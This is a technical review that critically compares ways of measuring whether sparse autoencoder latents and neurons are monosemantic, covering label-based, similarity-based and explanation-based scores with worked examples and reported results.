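It is less clear that the score measures monosemanticity. Fereidouni and colleagues reason that a unit with distinct activation levels for different concepts may still count as monosemantic. But suppose a unit's activation is always 1 on nouns, 2 on verbs, 3 on adjectives and 4 on adverbs. It gets a perfect score of 1 because the distributions don't overlap, even though it responds to every concept on the list.

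Their view has some merit, because the activation here shows which concept was present and so avoids the problem that mixed units pose for attribution. Fereidouni and colleagues also found that higher separability was associated with more precise removal of a single concept. But the weights are still ambiguous, because a weight that raises a later unit's activation for nouns raises it twice as much for verbs.

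The score also has a rule that gives a unit 1 if all its activations belong to a single concept. Without the rule, a unit that fires at a fixed level on half of all dog passages and never on tax law would score only 0.56 (if silence counts as an activation of 0), because it is silent on passages of both kinds. But the rule also gives a perfect score to a latent that fires only once in the dataset, so latents could score higher than neurons partly because they fire more rarely.

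### The Feature Monosemanticity Score

Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, start from a concept and look for the latents that represent it. They train a decision tree, a classifier that sorts texts by a series of thresholds, to tell from the latents' activations whether a text contains the concept. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. Their score has three parts:

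- Capacity, $a_0$, is the accuracy of the single best latent.
- Local disentanglement is $2(a_0 - a_1)$, where $a_1$ is the accuracy that the next-best latent achieves once the best one is gone.
- Global disentanglement is 1 minus the average gain in accuracy over $a_0$ as the tree uses more and more latents.

The Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) for one concept is

$$\text{FMS} = a_0 \times \frac{\text{local} + \text{global}}{2}.$$

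In Härle and colleagues' worked example, an autoencoder for Llama 3 8B has a capacity of 0.75. Without the best latent, accuracy falls only to 0.70, so local disentanglement is 0.10. Adding latents improves accuracy by 0.21 on average, so global disentanglement is 0.79. The score is $0.75 \times (0.10 + 0.79) / 2$, or about 0.33. They report 0.34, presumably because they used unrounded values.

A perfect score requires one latent to detect the concept without error and every other latent to be useless for detecting it. The second condition is close to what Zhang and Wang call non-redundancy, or one unit per concept. Suppose an autoencoder has two identical latents, each of which fires on all Arabic script and nothing else. Capacity and global disentanglement are both 1, but local disentanglement is 0 because removing one latent changes nothing. The score is therefore 0.5. Deleting one of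 the latents raises it to 1, although the other still responds to exactly the same inputs. Härle and colleagues accept this consequence, since they define a feature as monosemantic only if no other feature represents the concept equally well.

Low scores are also hard to interpret. If no latent carried any information about the concept, capacity would be 0.5, local disentanglement 0 and global disentanglement 1, for a score of 0.25. The ordinary autoencoders that Härle and colleagues trained averaged 0.27, barely above this baseline, even though their best latents were right 70% of the time. They also tried a harmonic mean of the two disentanglement terms, which is close to 0 if either term is, and the average fell to 0.03. They preferred the ordinary mean because the harmonic mean is very sensitive to small fluctuations when one term is near zero.

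### Guided autoencoders

Härle and colleagues also used labels to train autoencoders. A guided sparse autoencoder reserves one latent for each labelled concept, and an extra term in the training loss penalises the difference between that latent's activation and the label. The 26 concepts were toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information, such as email addresses and phone numbers.

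Guidance raised the average FMS from 0.27 to 0.52 and the average capacity from 0.70 to 0.86. An ordinary autoencoder needed 41 latents on average to match the accuracy of one guided latent. In one example text containing a username, the ordinary autoencoder's latents for usernames and email addresses either both fired or neither did, while in the guided one only the username latent fired strongly.

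The improvement is real, but some of it is expected, because the latent was trained on the kind of label later used to score it. The result shows that supervision can concentrate a chosen concept in one latent, but it doesn't show that the language model itself represents the concept in one place. The method also requires labels for every concept, which quickly becomes impractical, and stronger guidance made reconstruction slightly worse.

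Toxicity improved least, from 0.26 to 0.37. Härle and colleagues suggest that the concept is too complex for a single latent and might work better as several narrower ones, such as hate speech and profanity. In the guided autoencoder, the reserved latent fired throughout toxic sentences, while the second-best latent fired only on swear words. The swear-word latent represents a narrower and arguably clearer concept, but it predicts the label "toxic" less accurately. Where a dataset labelled only whole texts, every token got its text's label, so training pushed the toxicity latent to fire on harmless words in toxic sentences.

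### Words with several meanings

In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders with ambiguous words. Their dataset has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs, as with "space" in "an open space in the jungle" and "the space between his teeth", and different meanings in the other half, as when one of the "space" sentences is about astronauts.

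For each sentence, they recorded which latent had the highest activation on the shared word. An autoencoder passes a same-meaning pair if the same latent has the highest activation in both sentences, and a different-meaning pair if different latents do. They calculated accuracy over all pairs, an F1 score for recognising same-meaning pairs, and the share of different-meaning pairs that the autoencoder passes. They call this last figure specificity, but it does not measure how many of a unit's firings involve the concept.

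No single figure is safe to use alone, as two useless autoencoders show. One picks its top latent at random from thousands, and the other always has the same top latent:

| Autoencoder | Different-meaning pairs passed | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| Random top latent | About 100% | About 0 | About 50% |
| Same top latent every time | 0% | 0.67 | 50% |

Minegishi and colleagues confirmed that a random autoencoder reaches the maximum score on different-meaning pairs. They recommend accuracy or F1 for anyone who wants a single number. Based on the table, accuracy seems safer, because a latent that ignores meaning and responds only to the word would still reach an F1 of 0.67.

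Most of the tests used GPT-2 small. Accuracy improved as the autoencoders grew, but levelled off once they had about 64 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions. Autoencoders with a plain ReLU had higher F1 scores than JumpReLU and TopK, two newer designs meant to reconstruct activations better with fewer active latents. Different-meaning pairs were easier to separate from about the sixth layer onwards, where reconstruction was worse. Like the tests on artificial data, these results suggest that better reconstruction doesn't guarantee more monosemantic latents.

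The test has a weakness that Minegishi and colleagues point out themselves. The latent with the highest activation may have nothing to do with the word's meaning, and might track its position or grammar instead. Ait Hou and Hwa avoid relying on the top latent by comparing each unit's average activations for the two meanings, $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, relative to the spread of its activations, $\sigma$:

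$$\frac{|\mu_A - \mu_B|}{\sigma}.$$

They call a unit sense-selective if it scores above 2, and sense-blind if it scores below 0.5 and is also fairly active. In the models they tested, fewer than 1% of neurons were sense-selective.

Neither method directly measures how many concepts a unit tracks. A latent that fires on outer space and on recipes could help an autoencoder pass the test for "space", because none of the test sentences for that word are about cooking. A latent that fires on the word "space" in every sense would make the autoencoder fail, even though the latent tracks a single word perfectly. The test is informative about monosemanticity only if the concepts of interest are meanings rather than words.

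### Concepts that nobody labelled

The problem in the recipe example is general, because most of these scores don't change when a unit responds to a concept that isn't among the labels.

Neuroscientists faced the same problem with a neuron in a human patient that seemed to respond only to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. According to *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018), the researchers had shown the patient only about 100 images, and a later estimate was that 50 to 150 other images would also have activated the neuron. The paper avoids this problem by studying networks that classify simple patterns, so that it can test every possible input, which nobody can do for a language model. Similarly, Zhang and Wang say that researchers can directly check a sparse autoencoder for one concept per unit only when they already know how concepts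 and units are related, as in artificial data.

Some scores are more likely than others to miss concepts that haven't been labelled. On a dataset of Korean and French news labelled by language, the neuron that responds to citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean could look like a perfect Korean detector. Its separability score and FMS could both be high, because the other three concepts never occur in that dataset. The Arabic-script test is less vulnerable to this problem because it counts every firing on ordinary text, including unlabelled text. If each of the four concepts accounted for a quarter of the neuron's firings, a similar test for Korean would give it a specificity of 25%. That result would show that the neuron often responds to something other than Korean, but not whether those firings come from three other concepts or are unrelated errors.

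## Scoring a unit by how similar its activating inputs are

Researchers can score a unit without labelled inputs by checking how much the inputs that activate it resemble each other. A unit that fires on both cats and cars should then get a low score even if nobody has labelled the cars. But the score depends on who or what judges the resemblance, which may be another neural network, the sparse autoencoder itself, a person or a language model.

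### The MonoSemanticity score

Pach, Karthik and colleagues proposed a score of this kind for image models in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025). Their MonoSemanticity score is the average similarity between pairs of images, with the most weight on pairs that activate the unit strongly. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run a large, varied set of images through a separate network, called the encoder, which turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding.
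2. For each pair of images $n$ and $m$, calculate the cosine similarity $s_{nm}$ of their embeddings.
3. Rescale the unit's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and call the results $a_n$.
4. Average the similarities, giving each pair the weight $a_n a_m$:

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m \, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m}.$$

Suppose the set contains two photographs of parrots, one of a ruler and one of a boat. The parrots have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler. A unit has rescaled activations of 1 and 0.8 on the parrots, 0.1 on the ruler and 0 on the boat, so the boat has no effect. The score is 0.75, because the pair of parrots gets most of the weight. If the unit's activation on the ruler were 1, the score would fall to 0.35.

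The weights remove the need to choose a fixed number of top images to compare, which would suit some units better than others. But the score measures similarity, not the number of concepts. If a unit fires equally on many images of two unrelated things, with a similarity of 0.8 within each group and 0 between them, about half of the pairs are mixed and the score is about 0.4. A unit for a single varied concept, such as the "grocery store" neuron that fires on apples, cashiers and shop fronts, could get the same score.

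### Comparison with human judgement

Pach and colleagues tested whether people agree with the score by showing them two grids of images at a time. Each grid held the 16 images that most strongly activated one unit. They asked, "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" They used 1,000 pairs of units and recruited 71 people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Three people judged each pair, and the majority answer counted.

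The majority chose the unit with the higher score in 82.8% of cases, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Agreement was only 56.6% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and it rose steadily to 100% for differences between 0.8 and 0.9. A difference in score is therefore a good guide to people's judgments only when it is large.

Half of the question was about similarity, so the study is better evidence about similarity than about monosemanticity. Participants also saw only the 16 images that activated the unit most, so they couldn't notice a second concept that appeared only at weaker activations.

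### Width, sparsity and type of autoencoder

Pach and colleagues used the score to compare autoencoders trained on CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a shared space. One type, BatchTopK, limits how many latents are active on average. The other, Matryoshka, adds the requirement that smaller groups of latents reconstruct the input without help from the rest. For the last layer of CLIP, with about 20 active latents per image, the scores were:

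| Latents per dimension of the layer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, best latent | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| BatchTopK, average | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Matryoshka, best latent | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Matryoshka, average | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The best latent's score usually rises with width, but the average score peaks at four to eight latents per dimension and then falls. The best score is weak evidence in favor of wide autoencoders, because more latents mean more chances of a high score, and a latent that fires on just two nearly identical photographs scores close to 1. The number of high-scoring latents does increase with width, even where their share falls. The average is also limited because it counts every latent equally. Zhang and Wang found that the latents that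 contribute most to the total activation tend to be less interpretable than the rest.

Sparsity had a larger effect. With 16 latents per dimension, the average score rose from 0.07 to 0.37 as the number of active latents per image fell from 50 to 1. But reconstruction worsened, with the share of variance explained falling from 75% to 31%. Similarly, Matryoshka autoencoders scored higher than BatchTopK ones of the same width but explained two or three percentage points less variance.

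CLIP's own neurons scored far lower than the latents, at about 0.01. The best and worst neurons had the same score to two decimal places, which suggests that the score wasn't measuring anything specific to each neuron. The rescaling step may be the reason. These neurons can be positive or negative, so a typical image ends up near the middle of the range rather than at 0. If a neuron had a rescaled activation of 1 on 50 photographs of parrots and 0.5 on 49,950 other photographs, pairs of parrots would have about four millionths of the total weight, and the score would be almost the same as the average similarity of two random images. A latent that is 0 on most images doesn't have this problem. Latents may well be more monosemantic than neurons, but the gap in scores probably exaggerates the difference.

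The score also favours narrow concepts. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka autoencoder on photographs of living things, with groups of latents matched in size to the levels of biological classification. The average score was 0.06 for the first three latents and 0.24 for the last and largest group. Later latents tended to fire on more closely related species. A latent for all birds would score lower than one for parrots, even if both were monosemantic, because birds look less alike than parrots do.

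### Dependence on the encoder

Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, object that the score depends on the encoder. Some encoders give even unrelated images similar embeddings. The average cosine similarity between images was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 (another model of images and text) and 0.07 for DINOv3, a model trained only on images. MonoSemanticity scores followed the same order.

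Pach and colleagues' results support the objection. The same CLIP neurons scored about 0.01 when the encoder was DINOv2 and about 0.48 when it was a smaller version of CLIP. The higher score is close to the average similarity of 0.52 that Filus and Pokuciński measured for CLIP, as one would expect if a neuron's score is roughly the similarity of two random images.

A simple correction removes most of the difference. If $b$ is the score of the original neurons, we can measure how far a latent has moved from that baseline towards a perfect score:

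$$\frac{\text{MS} - b}{1 - b}.$$

The Matryoshka autoencoder with four latents per dimension had an average score of 0.23 with DINOv2 and 0.62 with CLIP, which became 0.22 and 0.27 after the correction. The encoder also made little difference to the ranking of units in the user study, where CLIP scores matched people's judgments about as often as DINOv2 scores did. The objection is therefore stronger against comparing raw scores from different encoders than against ranking units with a single encoder.

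The score can also mislead when the encoder is the same model that the autoencoder was trained on. If that model places two unrelated kinds of image close together, a latent that fires on both will score well. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) deliberately uses the same model to measure similarity in the space that the autoencoder decomposes.

### The Tversky score

Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs no encoder, based on the psychologist Amos Tversky's idea that two things are similar if they share many features and differ in few. The features here are the latents of the autoencoder. A latent counts as active on an image if its activation is above its average in the training data, so each image becomes a set of active latents. The similarity of two images with sets $A$ and $B$ is

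$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cap B| + |A \setminus B| + |B \setminus A|},$$

the number of latents active on both images divided by the number active on at least one. The score of a latent is the average of this similarity over up to 1,000 random pairs of images on which the latent is active.

If one photograph activates latents for wings, beaks, feathers and sky, and another activates latents for wings, beaks, feathers and branches, they share three of five latents, so their similarity is 0.6. A latent for wings will often score well because wings usually appear with beaks and feathers. But a latent for the colour red may fire on a car, an apple and a dress. If each of those photographs activates three other latents and shares none of them with the others, the similarity of each pair is 1/7, or 0.14. The red latent then gets a low score even though it tracks one concept perfectly. Conversely,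 a latent that fires on both kettles and bread knives could score well despite tracking two concepts, because both objects are found in kitchens.

The score also depends on how the autoencoder divides up concepts. Suppose two images share only the latent for red and have one other latent each, giving a similarity of 1/3. If the autoencoder had learned a duplicate of the red latent, the images would share two latents out of four, and the similarity would be 1/2. The red latent would score higher even though it responds to the same inputs. The score therefore measures how consistent a latent is with the autoencoder's other latents, which is weaker evidence if the autoencoder is poor.

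Filus and Pokuciński recommend the score especially for natural images, where concepts often have a regular context. As a safeguard, they suggest checking how much the embeddings of a latent's activating images vary, which reintroduces an embedding model, but only as a secondary check.

They trained 18 autoencoders on each of the three models. For DINOv3, the rank correlation between the Tversky and MonoSemanticity scores of individual latents was above 0.75 in 16 of the 18. For CLIP it ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. They also tested whether autoencoders with higher average scores made it easier to delete a concept. For each of 100 image classes, they set to zero the latents that a simple classifier relied on most and measured how much its accuracy fell. With four latents removed, the correlation between an autoencoder's average score and the fall in accuracy was:

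| Model | Tversky score | MonoSemanticity score |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| DINOv3 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| BLIP2 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The Tversky score was the better predictor for CLIP, where the encoder problem is worst, but not for the other two. Sparsity may explain part of these correlations, because autoencoders with fewer active latents tended to have both higher Tversky scores and larger drops in accuracy.

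### Finding the intruder in a set of texts

Text is harder to compare than images because a latent may respond to a single word in a passage. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tried two methods on a small language model. In the first, a judge sees four passages that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and has to pick the intruder. The activating tokens are highlighted in the four passages, and random tokens are highlighted in the intruder. All four activating passages come from the same tenth of the latent's activation range, so the test covers weak activations as well as strong ones.

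Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 latents and were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Their accuracy was 78% on the strongest activations. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Across latents, the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, correlated with theirs at 0.84, so a model can do most of the scoring.

A polysemantic latent can do surprisingly well on this test. Suppose a latent fires equally often on passages about cats and about cars, and the intruder is about tax. The four activating passages all concern the same subject one time in eight, and the intruder is then obvious. They split two and two in three cases out of eight, and the intruder is again the odd one out. In the remaining half of cases they split three and one, so there are two odd passages and the judge has to guess between them. The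 expected accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{3}{8} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 75\%,$$

which is higher than the human average. The test shows that people can recognise what activates a latent, but a good score is compatible with two concepts.

In a variation, all five passages activate the latent, but one comes from a different part of its activation range. If a latent only indicates whether one concept is present, weak and strong activations should look alike, and the judge should do no better than chance, which is 20%. Llama 3.1 70B picked out a weak activation among strong ones 51% of the time. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these latents are not both monosemantic and binary. Some might instead measure how intense a property is, but then a strong activation should also stand out among weak ones, and it did not.

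Their second method is closer to the MonoSemanticity score. A small embedding model compares a passage with other passages that do and do not activate the latent. This method is much faster, but its scores correlated at only 0.48 with human accuracy on the intruder task. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the embedding reflects the passage as a whole rather than the highlighted token.

### Ratings by language models

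A simpler approach is to show a language model the activating inputs and ask how coherent they are. *fmxcoders* (2026) gives GPT-4o-mini a latent's top-activating tokens with some context and asks it to rate their shared meaning and their shared surface form, each from 0 to 1. A latent counts as semantic if the meaning rating is above 0.7 and the surface-form rating is below 0.3. As with any test based on top activations, a random direction can also look coherent. In BERT, the top sentences for random directions shared a pattern as often as those for neurons.

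The judge also has to decide how broad a category can be, and could group cats and cars together as "objects" and give the unit the highest score. The manual checks in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* were partly meant to catch categories that were too broad.

Some ratings of coherence apply to the explanation rather than the unit. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) describes directions in CLIP's weights with short lists of concepts, and a language model rates each list's coherence from 1 to 5. A list containing "vintage toaster" and "hiking" would get a 1, while one containing "cat" and "feline fur" would get a 5. This uses no activating inputs. Listing the concepts closest to a direction gave very coherent lists, but these captured only a narrow part of the direction, and longer lists barely helped. A method designed only to reconstruct the direction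 accurately gave less coherent lists. A coherent explanation can therefore be badly incomplete, and choosing explanations for their coherence can make a mixed unit look monosemantic.

### Whether similar inputs activate the unit

All these scores start with inputs that activate the unit. If a latent fires on 50 passages about watermelons, the scores can show that those passages are alike, but not whether the latent also fires on other passages about watermelons.

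Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, directly test whether a latent activates on texts similar to those known to activate it. They collect 15 short passages that activate the latent, including the ten that activate it most strongly, and ask GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. The prompt contains no description of the latent, so a bad label can't cause a low score. In early trials, adding automatically generated descriptions to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

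They sampled 10,000 of the about one million latents in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. They kept 2,061, excluding those that fired too rarely and those that often stopped firing when the passages were shortened. Most of the remaining latents had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 (2%) fired on a fifth or fewer. These shares are small, but the excluded latents might have done worse.

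To check whether the new passages were simply bad imitations, Tian and colleagues had people compare single passages with a latent's activating examples, without knowing where each passage came from. People rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the latent as "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. They rated only one of the 62 failed passages unrelated. The latents therefore failed to activate on many inputs that looked right to people.

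A latent with low sensitivity may have gaps without being polysemantic, like the S latent that misses "short". It may also track something narrower that neither people nor the language model identified, such as watermelons as prizes. In that case the latent has no gap, and the label "watermelon" is too broad.

Average sensitivity fell with width, from 0.92–0.94 in autoencoders with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with about a million. It also fell with width in smaller autoencoders of seven types, including Matryoshka. At a given width, sensitivity was somewhat higher when more latents were active at once. Pach and colleagues found the opposite for similarity, where the average score rose when fewer latents were allowed to be active. The latents of a sparser autoencoder may therefore activate on inputs that are more alike, but miss more of the inputs they should activate on.

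Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often a latent stays active when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. They trained autoencoders of three widths on GPT-2, with three limits on the number of active latents. For relatively rare latents, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as the limit rose from 32 to 128, while width made almost no difference. Common latents remained fairly stable as width and the limit increased together. Their explanation is that rare latents often barely make it into the active set, so a small change in wording lets others displace them.

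The two studies disagree about both width and the number of active latents, but they didn't measure quite the same thing. Huang, Jiang and colleagues used much narrower autoencoders, with at most 12,288 latents, and their "rare" latents were active at least 0.5% of the time. Tian and colleagues included latents with as few as 15 activating examples in two million tokens. Rewording a text is also a different test from writing a new, similar one. A latent that fires on the phrase "make sure" ought to stop firing when the phrase is changed to "ensure", but a paraphrase test would wrongly count that as a failure.

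## Scoring a unit by how well a written explanation predicts it

Unlike labels and similarity scores, the standard automatic scores for language models require a written explanation of the unit. They measure how well a language model can predict the unit's activations from that explanation. This directly tests whether the explanation is accurate. Some papers also treat it as a measure of monosemanticity, which is a different property from the explanation's accuracy.

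### Simulation scoring

OpenAI introduced this approach in 2023 to explain the neurons of GPT-2. As Zhang and Wang describe it, the method has four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads five passages of 64 tokens that strongly activate the neuron. Beside each token is the neuron's activation, rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10.
2. GPT-4 writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
3. Given only the explanation, GPT-4 predicts a number from 0 to 10 for every token in some new passages.
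4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Researchers call this simulation scoring because GPT-4 simulates the neuron's activations. The new passages are either all random or a mix of five random ones and five that activate the neuron strongly. A score of 1 means the predictions correlate perfectly with the real activations. Only about one in 300 of OpenAI's explanations scored at least 0.8.

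Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* describes two checks on the method. An explanation might help GPT-4 predict activations in a way that people can't follow, so OpenAI tested whether people also preferred higher-scoring explanations, and they did. OpenAI also compared the correlation with a test that takes more compute, which replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's output changes. The correlation was a reasonable proxy for this test.

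A more serious weakness, according to EleutherAI, is that simulation favours broad explanations, such as "stop" for the neuron that fires only on "don't stop" and "can't stop". Suppose this neuron fires on 100 of the 1,000 occurrences of "stop" in a collection of text. Its specificity for "stop" is 100% and its sensitivity is 10%, so over the whole collection the correlation is only about

$$\sqrt{1 \times 0.1} = 0.32.$$

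A score that relies heavily on the strongest activations will be much too high, because nearly every "stop" in the passages that produce them follows "don't" or "can't".

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced the predicted numbers with yes-or-no questions. A typical sparse autoencoder latent is inactive on almost all text, so they argue that a good explanation should mainly separate the passages that activate the latent from those that don't.

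In detection scoring, a judge (again a language model) reads the explanation and a passage and says whether the latent fires anywhere in it. When Paulo and colleagues compared ways of writing explanations, they used 100 passages that activate each latent, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that don't. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the formula for a similar score in SAEBench, a public set of tests for autoencoders:

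$$\frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m].$$

Here $y_m$ is 1 if the latent fires in passage $m$ and 0 if it doesn't, $\hat{y}_m$ is the judge's prediction, and the term in the sum is 1 when the two agree. So the score is the share of passages on which the judge is right. If half the passages activate the latent, guessing gives 0.5.

A related test, called fuzzing, marks some tokens in each passage and asks the judge whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. The two tests catch different mistakes. For example, an explanation that names the right word but leaves out the context may score well on fuzzing but worse on detection, especially if the word is common.

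Detection and fuzzing cost much less than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 latents with a version of Llama costs $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing, compared with $3,600 by the cheapest form of simulation. Their scores seem no less trustworthy. Across 81 explanations, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

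The scores also depend on which passages the explainer is given. Explanations based only on passages with the strongest activations were concise and specific but often failed on weaker activations. When the passages covered the whole range of activations, some explanations were too broad to be useful.

### Reading a high score as monosemanticity

A high score is plausibly a sign that a unit is monosemantic, since OpenAI lists polysemanticity among the reasons a short explanation may fail to describe a neuron. Paulo and colleagues also found that latents scored significantly higher than neurons, as one would expect if latents are more monosemantic.

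In *Beyond Redundancy*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) use explanation scores as evidence of monosemanticity. They divided an autoencoder's latents among many small networks, called experts, and had several experts work on each input. This design scored higher than three alternatives, so they concluded that it makes latents more monosemantic.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) shows a language model the passages that activate a latent and asks for a "monosemanticity score" from 1 to 5, with a brief explanation. A 5 means a clear pattern with no exceptions, and a 1 means no discernible pattern. The model doesn't have to predict anything, but the score rests on much the same assumption as prediction-based scoring, that a pattern someone can state counts as one concept. A latent that activates on both cats and cars might well score 5, because "cats and cars" can be read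 as a clear pattern with no exceptions.

A method that gives each unit only one description can also hide the fact that a unit responds to several concepts. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) discusses a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 XL that earlier work by OpenAI had treated as monosemantic. Using PRISM, which allows several descriptions per unit, the paper found that the neuron responds to quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

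### Five concepts in one explanation

Zhang and Wang argue that explanation scores alone can't support a claim that an autoencoder's latents are monosemantic. In their view, the scores measure whether someone can convey what a unit responds to, however many things that is. Suppose one latent responds to five unrelated concepts and its explanation lists all five, while another responds to one concept and its explanation names it. The judge can predict both latents equally well, so both get the same score.

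The list can be short. "Academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text" is nine words. If those four kinds of text accounted for all of the neuron's firings, a judge with that description could get a perfect detection score. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that current scores don't account for an explanation's length, although they think shorter explanations are generally more useful. Penalising length would discourage long lists, but it would also penalise a single concept that takes many words to describe.

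In *Beyond Redundancy*, Xu and colleagues illustrate polysemanticity in older designs with a latent that responds strongly to both "travel" and "boxer". The explanation "travel and boxers" could predict that latent's firings very accurately, so the latent could get a high score on the measure they use as evidence of monosemanticity.

The objection is logically sound, but it is less clear how often it matters in practice. An explainer shown only the passages that activate a unit most strongly may miss concepts that activate it weakly, and the explanation then fails on passages about those concepts. Mixed units probably do score lower on average, so if a thousand latents score much higher than a thousand neurons, that is some evidence that the latents are less mixed. This evidence gets weaker as explainers improve, because a perfect explainer would find every concept that a mixed unit responds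 to, and being mixed would no longer lower the unit's score.

Low scores are just as ambiguous, because a monosemantic neuron would still score poorly if it represented a concept nobody has a word for.

### Ranking passages by activation

Zhang and Wang propose a score called Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), which changes both the choice of latents and the question the judge answers.

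A latent's dominance on a token is its share of the total activation there:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}.$$

A latent's dominance on a token is its share of the total activation, so if three latents fire with activations of 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Mean dominance averages this share over many tokens. In a typical autoencoder with thousands of latents, the ten that fire most often supply about 8% of the activation on each input. A simple average over latents gives these ten almost no weight, even though a researcher explaining an output will encounter them constantly. DAME therefore ranks the latents by mean dominance, divides them into four equal groups and samples 20 from each.

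Each sampled latent goes through the following steps:

1. A program sorts the passages by how strongly they activate the latent. The explainer reads the 20 strongest, without seeing the activation values, and writes one sentence of at most 15 words.
2. The program divides the remaining passages into groups with high, middle and low activation.
3. In each of 20 questions, the judge sees one passage from each group and uses the explanation to rank them.
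4. The score is the share of questions in which the judge gets the exact order right.

There are six possible orders, so guessing gives about 17%.

Ranking avoids a problem with fixed-scale scores. If a latent reaches 100 on one odd passage but otherwise fires between 2 and 4, a scale from 0 to 10 rounds all of its ordinary activations to 0. Ranking also tests whether the explanation distinguishes strong activations from weak ones, which a yes-or-no question can't do. Zhang and Wang's other complaint, that a random sample may miss a rare latent's firings, doesn't apply to Paulo and colleagues, who deliberately included 100 activating passages.

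To compare the scores, Zhang and Wang made up 80 artificial latents, each defined to activate strongly on one kind of scene, moderately on another and not at all on a third. They wrote a correct explanation of each latent and a false one that swapped the strong and moderate scenes. DAME gave the correct explanation the higher score in all 80 cases. A score based on predicting activations on a fixed scale, as in simulation, did so in 67, and none of the yes-or-no scores did so in more than 22.

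DAME is clearly the best of these scores at checking an explanation's claims about how strongly a latent fires. The comparison favours it, though, because the two explanations match on when the latent fires and differ only on how strongly, which is what DAME was built to test. The comparison is also between true and false explanations, not between monosemantic and polysemantic units, so it is evidence that DAME can identify a correct explanation but leaves open whether it can identify a monosemantic unit.

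### The most dominant latents

Zhang and Wang tested more than 600 autoencoders. The judge ranked the passages correctly in 61.8% of questions about the quarter of latents that contribute most to the activations, and in 64.1% of questions about the rest. Zhang and Wang conclude that the latents that contribute most are the least monosemantic.

The difference is only 2.3 percentage points, or about 12.4 correct answers instead of 12.8 on the 20 questions per latent. Because the sample is so large, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But in about 35% of the autoencoders, the most dominant latents did at least as well as the others.

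The gap also depends on the type of autoencoder. It was 5.9 points in BatchTopK autoencoders and 5.1 in TopK, but only 1.1 in plain ReLU. In Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders, the most dominant latents scored slightly higher than the rest. Zhang and Wang suggest that the training settings may explain these exceptions. Their Gated autoencoders typically had more latents active on each input than the layer had dimensions, so no latent could be very dominant.

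Results for larger models were mixed. The most dominant latents scored lower in 75% of the autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B, but in only 42% to 50% of those for three Qwen3 models. If there were no real difference, we would expect about half, so the Qwen3 results don't support the general claim.

The size of the gap depended heavily on which language models served as explainer and judge. Zhang and Wang tried every combination of two explainers and two judges on six autoencoders, and the average gap ranged from 3.3 to 18.8 points. The dominant latents scored lower on average in every combination, so the direction of the result is more convincing than its size.

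It is also unclear whether the gap reflects polysemanticity. Zhang and Wang chose two autoencoders with large gaps on DAME, of 11.8 and 9.5 points, and scored the same latents with a yes-or-no test. The gaps disappeared, which they take to show that the older kind of test fails to detect a real problem. But if the explanations of dominant latents left out whole concepts, we would expect yes-or-no scores to fall too, because the judge would wrongly predict that the latents don't fire on passages about those concepts. The result fits at least as well with the idea that it is harder to describe how strongly dominant latents fire than when they fire. Two autoencoders are too few to establish either reading.

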